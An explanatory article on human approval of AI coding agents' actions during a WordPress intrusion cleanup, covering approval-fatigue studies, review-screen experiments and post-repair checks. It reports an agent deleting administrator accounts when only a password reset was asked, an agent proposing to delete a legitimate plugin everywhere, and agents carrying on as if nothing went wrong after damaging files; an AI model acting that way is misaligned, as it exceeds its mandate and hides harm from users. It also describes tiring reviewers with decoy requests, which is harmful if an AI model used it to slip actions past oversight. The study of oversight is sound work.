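The agent worked on an uploaded copy, with outgoing email blocked and scheduled tasks switched off. It confirmed malicious PHP in three places, including the uploads folder. Another 28 plugins differed from their official versions, and 20 had no public version to compare against. The employee approved the changes that could destroy or replace data. The agent took a protected backup, moved the old plugins and theme to a quarantine folder that visitors could not reach, and installed WordPress from an official package.

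An approval request should name the exact action before the person agrees to it. In the edited transcript, the employee told the agent to reset all administrator passwords and to trust none of the accounts. The agent replied that it would delete all six accounts and keep their articles. This was a reasonable reading, because the employee had said that a new administrator could follow later, but deletion went further than a reset.

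The new site was clean at first but did not fully work. Some pages displayed raw code instead of their contents, one because of an outdated page in a cache and others because of a missing plugin. The agent installed replacements that it could verify and refused to reactivate a paid plugin from quarantine. At handover, two features still needed a fresh copy of a paid plugin or a small change to the site. The site was still on staging, with WordPress matching its official hashes and no PHP files in the uploads folder.

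Nobody established how the intruder had got in. Replacing the plugins, theme and administrator accounts closed several likely routes, but a stolen hosting password could still have let the intruder back in.

### The plugin that the agent wanted to delete

In mipyip's *51 Minutes to Contain. 3.5 Hours to Sign Off*, the operator of a group of WordPress sites describes an approval that prevented serious damage. One site started returning errors at 09:04. The operator logged in, recognised fake WordPress files and handed the case to Claude Code, which needed permission for every action on the server. The agent found persistence mechanisms that the operator had missed, and log entries showing that the break-in had happened eight days earlier. By 09:55, 51 minutes after the first error, the operator and the agent had removed everything they had found and restored the site.

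The agent also noticed a plugin with a suspicious name that had changed on every site at the same time. It concluded that the intruder had spread the plugin across the sites and proposed deleting it everywhere. The operator thought the timing did not fit the intruder's other activity and asked the agent to print the file instead. The plugin was part of a legitimate tool for managing the sites, and deleting it would have meant reconfiguring every site by hand.

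A fixed rule would have led to the same check that the operator credits to intuition from years of incident work. *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), published by the US Department of Defense, tells administrators to verify the origin and authenticity of any file that a detector flags. A patch would also have helped, because a patch that deletes a text file normally lists all its lines, so the reviewer would have seen the plugin's code without asking for it.

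While writing a report on the first break-in, the operator had the agent check every other site for the same traces. The agent found a second site where the intruder had a valid administrator's password but had not yet changed any files. The malware scanner on the two servers had detected neither break-in. The operator estimates that the same work would have taken days without an agent, but the account comes from a page that advertises the operator's consulting services, and nobody repeated the work by hand.

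### How often people approve the wrong thing

The operator examined one proposal closely. People who review hundreds of proposals become less careful, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

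An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining their reviews with the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people repairing their own shop might take more care. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

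More requests can therefore mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500. The second covers more actions, but a tired reviewer may approve a dangerous one among hundreds of routine requests. An intruder could exploit this by leaving hundreds of decoy scripts, each leading to another proposed deletion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers in this way.

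Many approval requests also contain too little information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code. Of the damage whose outcome was known, 40% was at least partly permanent. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. The reports are mostly user complaints, so they do not show how often agents cause damage.

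Better screens can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
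| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Whether stating the consequence helped further is uncertain, because the two best screens differed by only ten unsafe approvals out of 120 each. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Each reviewer made only 12 decisions, so the study hardly tested the effect of fatigue.

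Some requests look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. For example, if an intruder uploaded a webshell to the photograph folder on 12 October, restoring that folder from the 18 October backup would bring the webshell back.

### Asking for fewer and clearer approvals

Approval works better when people make a few decisions with the relevant facts in front of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read plans more closely, though plans may simply give them more to disagree with. The shop's owner could therefore approve one repair plan and then a few patches, instead of hundreds of commands.

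Each patch should make one repair and be short enough to read in full. A reviewer can easily miss a bad line in a patch that closes the upload form and also tidies 40 other files. Files from official packages do not need line-by-line review, because the reviewer can approve the package's source and hash instead.

Grouping changes by risk saves the reviewer's attention for the dangerous ones:

| Risk | Example | Approval |
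|---|---|---|
| No change to the evidence | Searching a read-only copy | None |
| Staging only | Testing a new plugin | One for the whole batch |
| Live, with a tested way back | The upload patch or the footer script | One reviewer for each change |
| Live and hard to reverse | Erasing the old server or deleting a backup | Two reviewers and a waiting period |

If two reviewers each approved 24.2% of unsafe changes and made independent mistakes, both would approve only about 6%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both start with the agent's persuasive explanation, so the second reviewer should read the changed lines and the evidence before that explanation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who trust automated output too much stop forming their own understanding of the task.

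When reviewers reject a change, they should name the result to avoid as well as the command. For example, "Do not remove this plugin by any method" is clearer than refusing one deletion command. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests and could not tell whether the agent's next approach still respected the intended limit.

Software can also hold changes back until someone has seen their effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's edits separate until the user accepts them. The agent cannot accept its own edits. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes were still held back, so the user could reject them. YoloFS covers only files, so database changes and revoked keys would still need the other precautions.

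A hosting company with many cases can test its reviewers the way Anthropic tested its participants, by occasionally adding a wrong but harmless patch to the staging queue. If reviewers approve it, the company has to send them fewer or clearer requests.

### Checks after the repair

RimuHosting treats "clean", "working" and "ready to launch" as separate results that each need their own checks. For "clean", the operator at anchor.host requires two consecutive clean checks before declaring a site safe. The two checks should search different places, including the database.

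The timing of the checks also matters because the shop's known task ran every ten minutes, but an unknown one may be slower. The malware in the earlier Monarx campaign repaired itself every six minutes. In the later campaign, it had an hourly reinstallation task, contacted its server about every ten hours, and used a service worker that could wait until an administrator next opened the site. The shop's investigator should therefore look for returning files after ten minutes, after a few hours and on the next day, and again after an administrator first logs in and after the server restarts.

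To check that the shop works, a tester should place an order with a test card, check that the confirmation email arrives, upload a photograph and open the main types of page on a computer and a phone. The tester should clear the cache first, or they may see pages from before the repair. They should run these tests on staging and again after the launch, because the live site uses different keys and settings.

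After the launch, the owner needs a record of the repaired shop. It should include the hashes of all files and lists of the administrators, the scheduled tasks and the outside addresses that the pages load code from. A program on another machine can compare the shop with this record every day and report differences. The owner updates the record after each approved change, so any remaining difference needs an explanation.

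The shop should also keep its web logs for longer than 14 days and send a copy to another machine. If the intruder returns, the investigator will have the kind of records that were missing this time.
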